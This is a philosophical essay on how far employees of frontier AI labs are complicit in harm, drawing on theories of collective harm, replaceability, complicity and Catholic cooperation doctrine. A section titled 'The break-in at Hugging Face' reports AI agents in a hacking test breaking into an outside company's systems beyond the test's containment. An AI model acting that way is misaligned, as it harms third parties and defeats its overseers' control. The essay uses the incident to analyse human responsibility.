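In Parfit's most famous case, a thousand torturers each turn a dial up by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference made by any single notch, but all thousand together put him in agony. Parfit suggested that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Julia Nefsky asks why one torturer's act should count as part of the harmful set if it changes nothing. She notes that Parfit later admitted that his rules for deciding which acts belong to the set left out the ones he wanted to condemn.

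Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, denies that there could be torturers who each turn a dial up one notch without making a difference the victim can feel. If the victim were asked at every notch whether he is in pain, he would say no at the start and yes at the end. His answer must therefore change somewhere, and whoever turned the dial at that point made a difference he could feel. Nefsky (2011) replies that pain may have no sharp boundary, so a change in the victim's answer need not mean that that notch made him feel worse. Richard Yetter Chappell sides with Kagan in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera. He thinks that either many of the acts each do a very small harm or a few of them trigger a large one, and that the expected harm is much the same either way.

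Kagan treats most everyday cases as ones where an act has a small chance of triggering a large effect. If a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, and orders another crate whenever he has sold 25, most purchases change nothing. But a customer who doesn't know how many others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more chickens, so on average she is responsible for one chicken. The size of the crate doesn't affect this average, because a purchase is proportionally less likely to trigger a larger order.

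Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, gives an example in which a buyer's expected effect is far below the average effect. Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000 and gets rid of the rest. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One customer could in principle trigger those 5,000 extra shirts, but the chance that sales will be exactly 18,001 is far below 1 in 5,000. So the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero, even though Richard prints shirts only because people buy them. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers, and that someone who knows about them can't assume her own effect equals the average.

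Whether frontier labs have such buffers depends on what is delaying them. If a finished training plan has to wait three months for a new data centre, an engineer who completes her part a day early probably hasn't sped anything up. If the plan is late and the chips are idle, finishing her part a day early lets training start a full day sooner. Because labs are racing one another, they have strong reasons to remove both kinds of slack, whereas Richard doesn't mind waste. Budolfson's objection is therefore probably weaker here than for T-shirts, but it still means that nobody can infer an engineer's effect from the size of her lab.

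Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that an act can help towards an outcome without changing it, as long as it contributes to real progress and isn't superfluous. Her work is mainly about why people should join in good causes, but the idea seems to apply to bad ones too. On this view, an engineer who fixes a fault in a training run has helped to produce the model, and that contribution can matter even if a colleague would have fixed the fault that afternoon.

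### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that 10,000 people at the labs contribute equally to bringing advanced AI forward by one year. Each then accounts for about 53 minutes. Suppose also that the world needed that year to prepare, and that losing it adds one percentage point to the chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people alive. That is 82 million expected deaths, or 8,200 for each of the 10,000. If other people would have done 90% of the work anyway, each person's share falls to 820. All these inputs are invented, only to show how the reasoning works.

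Before any allowance for replacement, each engineer has raised everyone's risk of death by one in a million, though most likely nobody dies because of her. That increase equals HSE's yearly limit for a broadly acceptable risk. An engineer who looked only at her own part could therefore call it negligible, and so could each of the other 9,999, even though together they added a 1% chance of killing everyone. They would be repeating the bandits' mistake. HSE's limit applies to the whole danger a person faces from an activity, not to one worker's part in it.

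The calculation also treats an average share as the difference one person makes, which Parfit and Budolfson warn against. Perhaps a few researchers with an important idea bring AI forward by weeks, while several thousand others don't bring it forward at all. An engineer can reasonably use the average if she doesn't know which group she belongs to, but not if she knows that nobody has ever used her code.

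Developing AI sooner also brings its benefits sooner. Suppose AI would lead to treatments that prevent half of the world's 62 million deaths a year, and the world gets these treatments one year earlier. That would save 31 million lives, or 3,100 for each of the 10,000 workers. The table shows the net effect under three guesses about what losing a year of preparation would do.

| Change in the chance of extinction from losing the year | Expected deaths per worker from that change | Lives saved per worker by earlier medicine | Net effect per worker | Net effect if others would have done 90% of the work |
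|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 1 percentage point | 8,200 more | 3,100 | 5,100 more deaths | 510 more deaths |
| Up 0.1 points | 820 more | 3,100 | 2,280 fewer deaths | 228 fewer deaths |
| Down 0.1 points | 820 fewer | 3,100 | 3,920 fewer deaths | 392 fewer deaths |

With these medical benefits, the job does more harm than good if the lost year adds more than about 0.38 percentage points to the risk. That threshold would be about 0.08 points if AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, and about 0.76 points if it prevented all of them.

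Counting years of life can also change the result. If the new treatments add ten years to each life they save, while the average person would lose forty to extinction, the gain in the middle row disappears. Treatments that added centuries would not necessarily restore the gain, because the people killed in a catastrophe would lose those centuries too.

Experts disagree about whether speeding up AI by a year makes things worse. For its *Anonymous advice* on jobs that advance AI capabilities, 80,000 Hours approached 22 people it considered well informed, and 11 replied. One thought that such work mainly brings everyone's destruction closer, because some safety problems take many years to solve however capable the available models are. Another thought the considerations on each side were about equally strong, because if AI arrives sooner, there is less time for safety research, but fewer organisations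 may be building it at the critical moment. A third argued that spending more on large models now could make growth slower and safer later.

Replaceability doesn't help to settle any of this, because in the table it makes both the harms and the benefits ten times smaller, which doesn't change whether the job does more good than harm. An engineer who says that the harm would have happened without her has to accept that the cures would have happened without her too. Replaceability can change the overall balance from good to bad, or the reverse, only when the replacement would do the job differently. George's rival would pursue the research with more zeal, so less of it gets done if George takes the job. An engineer could make a similar claim if the runner-up would be more reckless than she is, but labs hire for skill, and she would need some evidence about the other candidates.

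### When a smaller effect is not enough

Someone who judges acts only by their expected results should accept a calculation like this one if its inputs are good enough. On that view, if others are certain to do the harm whatever she does, she has no reason to stay out. Chappell accepts this implication in *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020). He thinks it is sensible to let a person off in such a case, and that the fault lies with the people who are determined to do harm. He has a point, at least about sacrifices that would achieve nothing. It isn't obvious, for example, that one villager must stop fishing in a lake that everyone else is certain to empty.

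The same reasoning gives a strange result for a contract killer. If the client has a second killer waiting, the victim will die anyway, yet almost nobody thinks this entitles the first one to take the money. Even MacAskill, the philosopher who did most to bring replaceability into career choice, excludes careers he calls "reprehensible", such as hit man or concentration camp guard, partly because the moral reasons against them don't depend on results. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that Williams is right about George. He therefore applies replaceability only to jobs that are not already wrong on other grounds, and replaceability can't show that a job at a frontier lab meets that condition.

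80,000 Hours reaches a similar view from common sense. It says that if you believe the work is harmful overall, there is a strong moral case for not doing it yourself, even if someone else would. Budolfson thinks that a single shopper makes almost no difference, but still says that a person who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights, even if the victim would have suffered just as much otherwise. An employee's part in any harm is less direct than an attacker's, and much depends on whether the lab's work wrongs anyone and how closely the employee is involved in it. But if she is taking part in a serious wrong, other people's willingness to take the job doesn't make her participation permissible.

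## What makes a person complicit in what an organisation does?

An engineer who trains a frontier lab's models is clearly taking part in what the lab does. An accountant at the same lab may have no connection to the models except that she pays for the computers they run on. If the lab does something seriously wrong, is she taking part in it too?

An accomplice makes a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book of the same name, the doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin distinguish accomplices from two other groups. People who carry out a wrong together are co-principals, and each is fully responsible for it. People whose involvement has no causal effect, such as someone who pardons a wrong long afterwards, are not complicit in it, though they may be open to other criticism.

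A getaway driver is a principal in a bank robbery, like the people with the guns. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a blog post about the book, gives two examples from technology. A researcher who improves a facial-recognition algorithm contributes to the harm that others later do with it, but consultants who adapt and install a tracking database for an oppressive regime are co-principals in the oppression. By that standard, if building a dangerous model is wrong, the executives who decide to build it are principals, and the senior researchers who plan its training with them probably are too. Most other staff are at most accomplices.

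### Joining in

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in his book *Complicity* (2000) that people become accomplices by joining in. His central principle, quoted in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), is that I am accountable for what other people do if I intentionally take part in the wrong they do, and for what we do together "independently of the actual difference I make".

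Kutz explains taking part with the example of a picnic. If I buy the wine and you buy the cheese, neither of us has produced a picnic alone, but each of us went shopping for the sake of one. Each of us had what he calls a participatory intention, which is an intention to do one's part in something a group is doing. This intention entitles each of us to say "we had a picnic", and Kutz thinks it also entitles the victims of a joint wrong to hold each participant to account. He applies this to the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which about 8,000 airmen took part. So many planes dropped bombs that no ordinary crewman made a difference to the destruction. On Kutz's view, the survivors can still blame each crewman because he joined in the raid.

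Employees rarely think of themselves as joining in everything their company does. Kutz describes an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that it also uses them to make land mines. He may have doubts about the company's aims, but he takes part in them by continuing to work with it. Kutz also describes Miriam, a pacifist who does university research for the Defense Department on a technology that will probably end up in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that what she does there makes sense only as part of the larger project. A recruiter at a frontier lab who says she only fills vacancies is in much the same position, if she picks candidates for their ability to train models.

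Pauer-Studer thinks this reply relies too much on psychology, because some people can easily think of their job separately from its purpose. She asks instead whether someone's description of his job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution he works for. Her example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted corrupt concentration-camp officers. On her account, he couldn't coherently see himself simply as an honest judge, because his office depended on the principles of the SS. The test works best on an institution with a vicious purpose. It gives a less clear answer about the recruiter, whose employer also aims to sell useful software, help cure diseases and, by its own account, make AI safe.

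Kutz's principle seems to apply to everyone on the payroll and some people who aren't. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, another blog post, gives the example of someone who chooses to buy shares in a company whose negligence kills people. On this view, she has a moral problem even if she had no reason to know about the negligence. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would extend the principle to people who take part knowingly but without the intention Kutz requires.

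Kutz's principle applies to fewer people if we are careful about what the group is doing. Suppose a few surgeons at a hospital secretly sell organs. The hospital's accountant takes part in running a hospital, not in the organ trade. She loses that defence if the whole hospital exists to sell organs and she knows it. Likewise, a lab's accountant doesn't take part in a reckless release that three executives arranged among themselves. But someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% or more, and rejects the race defence, thinks that building ever more capable models is itself wrong. On that view, the principle covers the accountant, because she knowingly helps with the lab's main business. It also covers the chief scientist, but does little to show how much worse his position is than hers.

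### Making a contribution

A review of Gregory Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability* argues that Kutz is too quick to treat complicity as a problem about groups. Many accomplices never join the people they help. A shopkeeper doesn't join a gang by selling a crowbar to a man he knows is a burglar, and a company doesn't become part of a lab by supplying its electricity.

In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner argues that complicity depends on causation. Principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, but accomplices do so through principals. If I pay a hitman, he does the killing and I cause him to do it, and we each answer for our own act. Help makes someone an accomplice only if it makes a difference, so if I lend a burglar tools and she leaves them in the car, I have only tried to be an accomplice.

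If a burglar uses my tools, she might still have got in without them, in which case I haven't caused an extra burglary. Gardner responds with the example of an arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would. The dealer makes his own sales and prevents those his competitors would have made. Gardner argues that the dealer can't treat these as cancelling out, because he has to answer for his own sales and not for theirs. He may justify his sales by the ones they prevent, but only if he sells arms in order to prevent them.

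This adds a condition to the replaceability defence. An engineer who joined a lab for the money can't justify it afterwards by saying that she kept out someone more reckless. If she joined to keep him out, she can offer that defence, but she would still have to show that it's true. A utilitarian would object that her motives affect how we should judge her, not whether she should keep the job. That seems a fair point for an engineer deciding today whether to stay.

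Gardner also counts some failures to act as complicity. He thinks that all wrongdoing is everyone's concern, and that we leave most of other people's wrongs alone mainly because each of us is better placed to prevent our own. A manager who could stop a reckless experiment with one message is well placed to prevent it, so on Gardner's view he may be complicit if he doesn't send the message.

Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies with the case of the American government lawyers whose memoranda cleared the way for the abuse of detainees after the attacks of September 2001. The administration was so determined that much of the abuse would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused, and some of it may have happened before they wrote anything. Kutz thinks the lawyers can still be complicit, because an accomplice's help only needs the potential to make a difference, like a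 spare set of tools given to a burglar in case his own break. A safety adviser who signs off a release that the executives have already decided on is in a similar position. Gardner could answer that the memoranda did contribute, because they gave officials political cover and a possible defence in court, which may have made them more willing to continue. If so, he and Kutz disagree mainly about help that has no effect, which is probably uncommon inside a company.

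The more familiar worry about causal accounts is that they excuse everyone, since a large company would do much the same without any one employee. Katz, writing about shoppers in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, argues that a purchase contributes causally to a company's wrong even when there are so many other buyers that it makes no difference. Each payment is part of the company's revenue, just as each of seven votes helps to pass a motion that needed only five.

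That saves the causal account, but it again makes nearly everyone complicit. The accountant's payments keep the computers running, and the canteen staff feed the engineers. It would be absurd to treat the cook as equally complicit with the person who designs the training run, so a useful account must also allow for degrees of complicity.

### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Lepora and Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that an accomplice's blame depends on how bad the principal wrong is, how far she is responsible for her own act, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

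A person is responsible for contributing to a wrong only if she acts voluntarily, knows she is contributing, and knows that what she contributes to is wrong. Not knowing is no defence if she could and should have found out. If any of these conditions fails completely, she bears no blame as an accomplice. The size of her contribution depends mostly on how essential it is and how close it is to the wrong in the chain of causes. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin is essential to the murder, while a back-up assassin who never fires would have been essential only if things had gone differently. It also matters whether she helped make the plan and whether she could still undo her part.

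*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets the formula out as arithmetic:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

The formula multiplies every other factor by responsibility, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint bears no blame, despite contributing a great deal. An accomplice who doesn't share the robbers' purpose can still be to blame through the other three factors. The formula also allows an accomplice to be more blameworthy than the principal. Lepora and Goodin discuss a man who shoots a woman because someone else has threatened to kill his wife. The shooting is the worse act, but the person who made the threat acted freely and so bears more of the blame.

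*Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies the scheme to fertility clinics that push expensive extra treatments with little evidence behind them. A doctor who offers these treatments can be complicit without caring about the clinic's profits. She can see what the clinic advertises, and her contribution is central because the clinic can't provide most of the treatments without a doctor. A frontier lab depends on its researchers in the same way, whereas it depends on accountants only as any large company does.

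The formula is hard to apply because nobody can say what numbers to put in. Suppose a lab's wrong scores 10 for badness, and two employees each score 1 for being fully responsible for what they do. A reluctant engineer contributes half of what anyone could, 0.5, and doesn't share the lab's purpose at all. Her blame is 5. An enthusiastic recruiter contributes only 0.1, but shares the purpose at 80% of the maximum. If that maximum is 10, her blame is 1 + 8 = 9, nearly twice the engineer's. If the maximum is 2, her blame is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, about half the engineer's. Which of them is more to blame depends on the choice of scale, and no fact seems to settle which scale is right. The formula also adds the same amount of blame for shared purpose whether the wrong is shoplifting or mass murder, unless the score for shared purpose already takes badness into account.

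Our intuitions about closeness to a harm are not a safe guide to how much closeness should count either. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* reports experiments in which people blamed the person who carried out a harmful act more than the person who asked for it, even when a later act by the victim made the link to the harm less direct. Criminal law doesn't treat the person who carries out a crime as inherently more culpable. Perhaps most people are right to see a moral difference here, but perhaps they just find it easier to blame whoever they can picture doing the harm. Someone who trusts that intuition will be lenient with investors and executives, who are rarely present when the harm happens.

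I would keep the four factors and drop the arithmetic. The factors still support some comparisons. If two people are otherwise alike, the one who knows more, contributes more and shares the purpose more is more to blame. But the factors measure only the strength of the case against an act, and a strong enough reason can outweigh it. Lepora and Goodin draw on emergency medical work in conflict zones, where an aid group may have to supply a warlord to reach people who are starving. They think this can be right, but that the group should still admit it's helping a warlord.

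### Cooperation with evil

Catholic theologians have graded complicity for centuries, calling it "cooperation with evil". In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that a servant commits no mortal sin if, out of fear, he knowingly lets his master stand on his shoulders to climb through a window and rape a woman. Theologians then had to explain which kinds of help a frightened or needy servant could give. The scheme they settled on owes most to the eighteenth-century writer Alphonsus Liguori.

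In Catholic moral theology, cooperation is formal if the helper shares the wrongdoer's bad purpose, and formal cooperation is always wrong. Cooperation is material if she only foresees that her act will help. Material cooperation can be permissible when the act is innocent in itself and she has a proportionate reason for it. She needs a stronger reason if the wrong is worse, if her help is proximate rather than remote, or if the wrongdoer could hardly manage without her. In December 2020 the Vatican's doctrinal office applied these rules to permit Covid-19 vaccines that depended on cell lines from aborted fetuses. It judged that recipients cooperated only remotely with the abortions, and that the danger of the pandemic was reason enough where no other vaccine was available.

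An accountant at a frontier lab who needs the salary and has no enthusiasm for superintelligence is a remote, material cooperator. Her wages would normally be a good enough reason to keep the books of a company that, say, misleads its customers. It is much harder to call them a proportionate reason if the company has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The theologians give no scale for judging proportion, just as Lepora and Goodin give none for their weights, but they do add a limit: no benefit can justify formal cooperation. That limit could apply at a lab even though hardly anyone there wants a catastrophe. If the wrong is exposing people to the risk, and a researcher deliberately does what exposes them, hoping for the best isn't much of a defence.

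*Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, insists that people remain accountable at each stage when they use AI to make decisions. In his encyclical of May 2026, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV tells developers that they bear "a particular ethical and spiritual responsibility", because every design choice reflects a view of humanity. His appeal, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Pope Leo XIV issues encyclical Magnifica Humanitas on safeguarding the human person* (2026), asks them for transparency and responsibility towards the communities they affect. He also includes investors among the people who shape AI, writing that technology takes on the characteristics of those who "devise, finance, regulate and use it" (quoted in Global Sisters Report). But these passages appeal to conscience in general terms and don't classify anyone's work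 as formal or material, proximate or remote cooperation, so a Catholic accountant at a lab would have to apply that older scheme herself.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, and some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company outside the test. A person can be complicit only if another party has done wrong. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems bear no moral responsibility. If that is right, the agents did no wrong, and the wrong, if there was one, was that people ran a dangerous test without adequate containment.

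If the people in charge took every reasonable precaution, nobody was complicit, though OpenAI would still owe Hugging Face help in putting things right. If they were careless, Gardner's account treats whoever ran the test as principals because, like someone who lets a dangerous dog out of the yard, they didn't act through another responsible person.

Suppose four employees were involved. A trainer made the agents good at hacking, an evaluation designer set up the test, a manager approved it, and an accountant paid for the computing. The designer had warned the manager that the containment was weak, but the manager went ahead to meet a deadline.

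The manager is to blame under every account. He helped run the test, he could have stopped it, and he knew enough to see that he should. In Catholic terms, a deadline is far from a proportionate reason. The designer also took part, and her contribution was essential. Her warning counts in her favour, but it also proves that she knew. How much blame she bears depends on how free she was to refuse to run the test and whether she could have taken her concern to someone else.

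The trainer's complicity is harder to judge. The agents couldn't have broken in without her work, so her causal contribution is large. But if she reasonably believed that colleagues would contain them, she gets little or no blame for this wrong under Lepora and Goodin's formula. For Kutz, her complicity depends on what she took herself to be part of. If her team built the agents for this test and she knew how weak the containment was, she joined in running the test badly. If she handed over a model and went on to the next one, it's less clear that she did.

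The theories disagree most about the accountant. Her payment was a very distant cause of the break-in. She had no way of knowing that the test was unsafe, so on Lepora and Goodin's account she isn't to blame for the break-in at all. Kutz's answer depends on how we describe the wrong. She had no part in it if the wrong was running one test carelessly, but she helped with it every working day if the wrong was building agents faster than the company could learn to control them. Learning of the attack afterwards didn't make her complicit in it, but she can no longer say she doesn't know that such things happen.

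### Five questions to ask about any job

The accounts disagree about where complicity begins, but they treat many of the same facts about a person's work as relevant. Five questions cover those facts for any job connected with a frontier lab. None of them is about how bad the principal wrong is, because that is the same for everyone who contributes to it and depends on one's view of the risk. Each answer matters more the worse the wrong is. There is no formula for combining the answers, so weighing them when they conflict takes judgement.

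1. How central is the contribution? This depends on whether the lab could go ahead without work of that kind, how easily it could find someone else, and how many other people's decisions come between the work and the harm.
2. How much does the person know? Someone who reads the results of safety tests knows far more than someone who sees only invoices. What she could and should have found out counts too.
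3. Does she share the aim? The aim in question is to build more capable models despite the risk, not to cause a disaster. A researcher who longs for superintelligence shares it, while an electrician who would just as happily wire a hospital doesn't.
4. How free is she to refuse? An engineer with savings and three other offers can walk away from a task that a colleague might have to accept because his visa depends on the job.
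5. How much can she change? This question is about what to do next rather than whom to blame. Stanbury and colleagues think that a complicit doctor owes some meaningful response, such as challenging the clinic's practice, reducing her own part in it, or at least being open about it while raising her concerns. A manager who can postpone a dangerous test has more to do than that, and a technician who can only report a fault should still report it.

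## What do capabilities researchers owe?

Judged by these five questions, the researchers and engineers who make models more powerful have heavier duties than anyone else at a frontier lab except its executives. A lab can't build a stronger model without them, and few other people's decisions come between their work and the finished system. They see what a model can do before anyone outside the company. Many presumably share the lab's aim of building stronger models, and most could find another well-paid job. They are also hard to replace. One anonymous expert surveyed by 80,000 Hours describes AI as a small field in which the best researchers and engineers each account for a large part of total progress.

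The weakest part of this case is the claim that capabilities researchers know the most about the risks. Someone who spends her days making training code run faster may never read a safety report. Researchers also have reasons to interpret the evidence favourably. Another expert has noticed that people at labs tend to come to believe that making AI behave as intended will be fairly easy, and suspects wishful thinking and conformity. These researchers can find out more than almost anyone else, so they have a duty to look into the risks, but their confidence that the work is safe is not strong evidence that it is.

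### Which work speeds progress most?

Capabilities work includes very different jobs. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours judged that scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, contributes most to progress towards AI that could transform the world. At the time, scaling mostly meant pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. 80,000 Hours thought that better algorithms, model designs and data might also contribute substantially. It thought that post-training, which refines a model after pretraining, mattered less because the next generation's performance would depend mainly on the other factors. But it added that post-training makes better products, which attract investment.

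A month later OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length using reinforcement learning. In this method a model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. OpenAI reported that o1's results kept improving as it used more computing power for this training. Labs have since relied on the method for much of their progress in mathematics, coding and long tasks. Because it usually comes after pretraining, it counts as post-training, so the 2024 ranking now misplaces some of the most consequential work.

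The reasoning behind the ranking has held up better than its categories. One expert in the survey asks whether a project removes a bottleneck on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). That test still applies when the most important stage of training changes. The right-hand column of the table applies it to 2026, and the entries are rough judgements.

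| Kind of work | Effect on progress according to 80,000 Hours in 2024 | Probable effect in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs | Largest | Still large |
| Better algorithms, model designs and data | Possibly substantial | Large |
| Reinforcement learning on hard problems | Not ranked separately from other post-training | Large, perhaps the largest |
| Adjusting a finished model's tone, or building an app on it | Smaller | Small directly, though it brings in money |
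| Making models better at AI research | Not ranked | Potentially very large, since it could speed up all the rest |

How a researcher shares her results also matters. If she publishes a more efficient training method, every other lab can use it, including the reckless ones. The expert who proposed the bottleneck test thinks that limiting disclosure can sometimes remove the harm entirely, but calls such precautions brittle. Another expert predicts that teams that promise secrecy will publish enough hints to give their methods away, perhaps because they couldn't otherwise hire the best people.

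### Senior staff, junior staff and Claude

A researcher who chooses what a team will build usually bears more responsibility than a newcomer who carries out the plan, and she also has more power to change it. One expert would support taking a very senior capabilities job to lobby for safety, but would oppose taking a junior one for the same purpose. Seniority isn't a perfect guide, though, because a junior researcher can have an important idea. Another expert says that someone whose insight would bring AGI forward by six months should probably not reveal it to her employer. This duty is more demanding than it sounds, because many employment contracts would require her to disclose the idea.

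AI models now do much of the work that junior staff used to do. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's data, summarised in *RSI Is the New AGI*, show Claude's success rate on open-ended problems rising from under 20% in September 2025 to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the amount of code is a poor measure of progress, but the upward trend is hard to doubt.

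In June people still made most of the decisions about which problems to work on. Anthropic calls the ability to tell which problems are worth solving "research taste", and HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* describes models' lack of it as the one gap that keeps people involved. The gap may be narrowing. In one test, Anthropic showed models the records of research sessions up to the point where the researcher took a wrong turn. Its Mythos Preview model picked a better next step 64% of the time, against 51% for an earlier model, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. The test used only sessions in which the researcher had gone wrong, so it doesn't show that the model has better judgement than researchers in general.

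On Porter and colleagues' account, no moral responsibility passes to Claude when it takes over work, but the responsibility is divided differently among people. Suppose 50 people at a lab choose the projects and 1,000 engineers write the code, and then Claude takes over the coding. An engineer who only wrote code that Claude can now write makes less difference than before, and her resignation would delay the work very little. The 50 people who choose the projects make more difference, because each of their decisions now leads to more work.

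Engineers who review Claude's work also take on responsibility, since they may be the last people able to stop a dangerous change. The Next Web and HotHardware both describe human review as a growing bottleneck, and Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code. A manager who drops the human check to save time becomes responsible for changes that no person has read.

Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which AI keeps speeding up the engineering while people stay in control of the research. In that case, responsibility would continue to concentrate in the people who direct and check the work. If AI instead learns to improve itself without them, the work that gave it that ability may be the most consequential capabilities work anyone has done.

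### How researchers defend the work

The defence that depends most on the employer is that the work strengthens the most careful company. 80,000 Hours gives some evidence for it: in 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that ties its safety measures to its models' capabilities, which seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within a year. A company probably needs leading models to have that influence. But 80,000 Hours also warns that commercial pressure pushes all the labs towards the same behaviour, and that employees are a biased source on their own company because people who believe in a lab are more likely to work there. It advises applicants to give more weight to what a company spends and signs than to what it says. Nolan (2026), for instance, reports that Anthropic's June essay urged an industry-wide pause while the company was preparing to go public.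 A company gives up far less by calling for a pause than by stopping. The defence is also no use to a researcher at the least careful company.

Capabilities work also pays for safety research. A commenter in the forum thread *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* puts spending on AI capabilities at $200 billion and on AI safety at $0.1 billion, and infers that a company which adds similar effort to both should speed up safety more. The commenter gives no source, but if the figures are roughly right, the argument works even for a company that spends far more on capabilities than on safety. A lab that spent $20 billion on capabilities and $0.2 billion on safety would add 10% to total capabilities spending and triple total safety spending. That still wouldn't make the world safer if the extra 10% produced dangerous models before safety researchers were ready for them. A researcher who relies on this argument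 also has to show that her own work pays for safety. If her improvement earns the lab another billion dollars and the lab spends nearly all of it on chips, she has mostly paid for more capabilities work.

Others share Bostrom's worry that chips would pile up during a slowdown and AI would then advance abruptly, leaving little time to study the intermediate models. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility, known as a hardware overhang, seriously. It also points out that OpenAI made a similar case for moving quickly while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was pursuing large computing ventures that would make a later jump bigger. This defence of moving quickly depends on chips piling up whatever the labs do, yet the labs' own orders are a major reason that manufacturers make so many. The defence is weakest for someone who works on automating AI research, because her project could cause the jump she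 says she wants to avoid.

Younger researchers often say that they are learning skills they will later use for safety. One expert in the survey agrees, arguing that one more researcher adds only about 1/6,000 to the field, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, and that the benefits to safety could be much larger. Many of those authors had nothing to do with frontier models, so a lab researcher's share of frontier progress is probably bigger. Even 1/6,000 of an enormous harm can be serious, as the calculation with 10,000 workers showed.

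80,000 Hours is wary of the skills argument because people can use it to excuse almost anything, but doesn't rule it out. The argument is most convincing from someone who can say what she needs to learn and when she will leave. Another expert worries about people who get comfortable, keep getting promoted and never move to safety work. The argument is also weaker now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, because skill at writing training code may not stay valuable for long.

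### What eleven experts advised

In its survey, 80,000 Hours asked whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities. The eleven answers date from June 2023 or earlier, because 80,000 Hours used them in a review published that month. By a rough count, four are against such work by default, two are broadly in favour, and five are conditional. 80,000 Hours chose respondents partly for their range of views, so the count doesn't show how common each opinion is among researchers and is less useful than the reasons given in the answers.

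Experts disagree about how much a single person matters. One who is fairly relaxed about these jobs thinks that one engineer's effect on progress is usually small, and that helping an organisation do better safety research can easily outweigh it. The expert who stresses how concentrated talent is thinks that a gifted researcher who chooses safety over capabilities both slows capabilities progress and speeds up safety research. This expert calls people who speed up progress for the sake of "friendly" labs extremely irresponsible.

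Another disagreement is about whether lost time matters. One opponent of capabilities work imagines a safety problem that takes 20 years to solve without AGI to study and 10 years with it. He supposes that someone would destroy the world with AGI five years after its invention. If AGI is ten years away, researchers could solve half of the problem before it arrives and the other half in the five years after. If capabilities researchers bring AGI forward by one year, 55% of the problem remains when it arrives, and solving that takes five and a half years, which is half a year too long. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a single year could matter even though safety research goes faster once AGI exists.

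The most unusual answer comes from an expert who thinks the danger depends mainly on whether the first few labs to reach very advanced AI can deal honestly with one another. This expert would accept a capabilities job at a large lab if the employee used honest means to make one lab think a rival was about 1% less likely to betray it, and thinks 0.1% might be too little. In the expert's view, someone who can't tell whether she is having that effect should stay out of capabilities research. Few researchers could measure this effect, so the condition would probably exclude most of them.

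### Acting on a 25% chance of a terrible mistake

A commenter on Soares's online essay *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* pleads for morally stigmatising people who work in the AI industry. In a 2025 forum discussion, a capabilities researcher at Anthropic objected to language of that kind. He thinks his own work reduces existential risk on balance, but sees around a 25% chance that it is a "horrible mistake" and immensely harmful, which is different from a 25% chance that everyone dies. He considers capabilities work at other labs probably bad for the world.

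Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 75% chance that his work lowers the risk of extinction and a 25% chance that it raises it. If only expected results count, those odds are good enough as long as the possible harm is less than three times the possible benefit. For example, if the work would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million if he is right and raise it by two in a million if he is wrong, it reduces the risk on average. If it would instead raise the chance by four in a million when he is wrong, it increases the risk on average. He therefore needs some idea of how large the harm and the benefit would be, as well as how likely each is.

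Most people would object to a stranger making this bet with their lives, even at good odds. A chemist who was 75% sure that a new drug would help everyone, and 25% sure that it would be a disaster, would not be justified in putting it in the water supply. The researcher can reply that staying out is also a bet. The chemist's neighbours were in no danger before she acted, whereas he thinks there is a 75% chance that his leaving would put people in more danger. This is a good reply, but an incomplete one. If he stays out and the work would have helped, he has failed to help people, whereas if he does the work and it makes things worse, he has helped to cause the harm. The duty not to harm people is generally stronger than the duty to aid them, so to justify the work, its expected benefits must clearly outweigh its expected harms.

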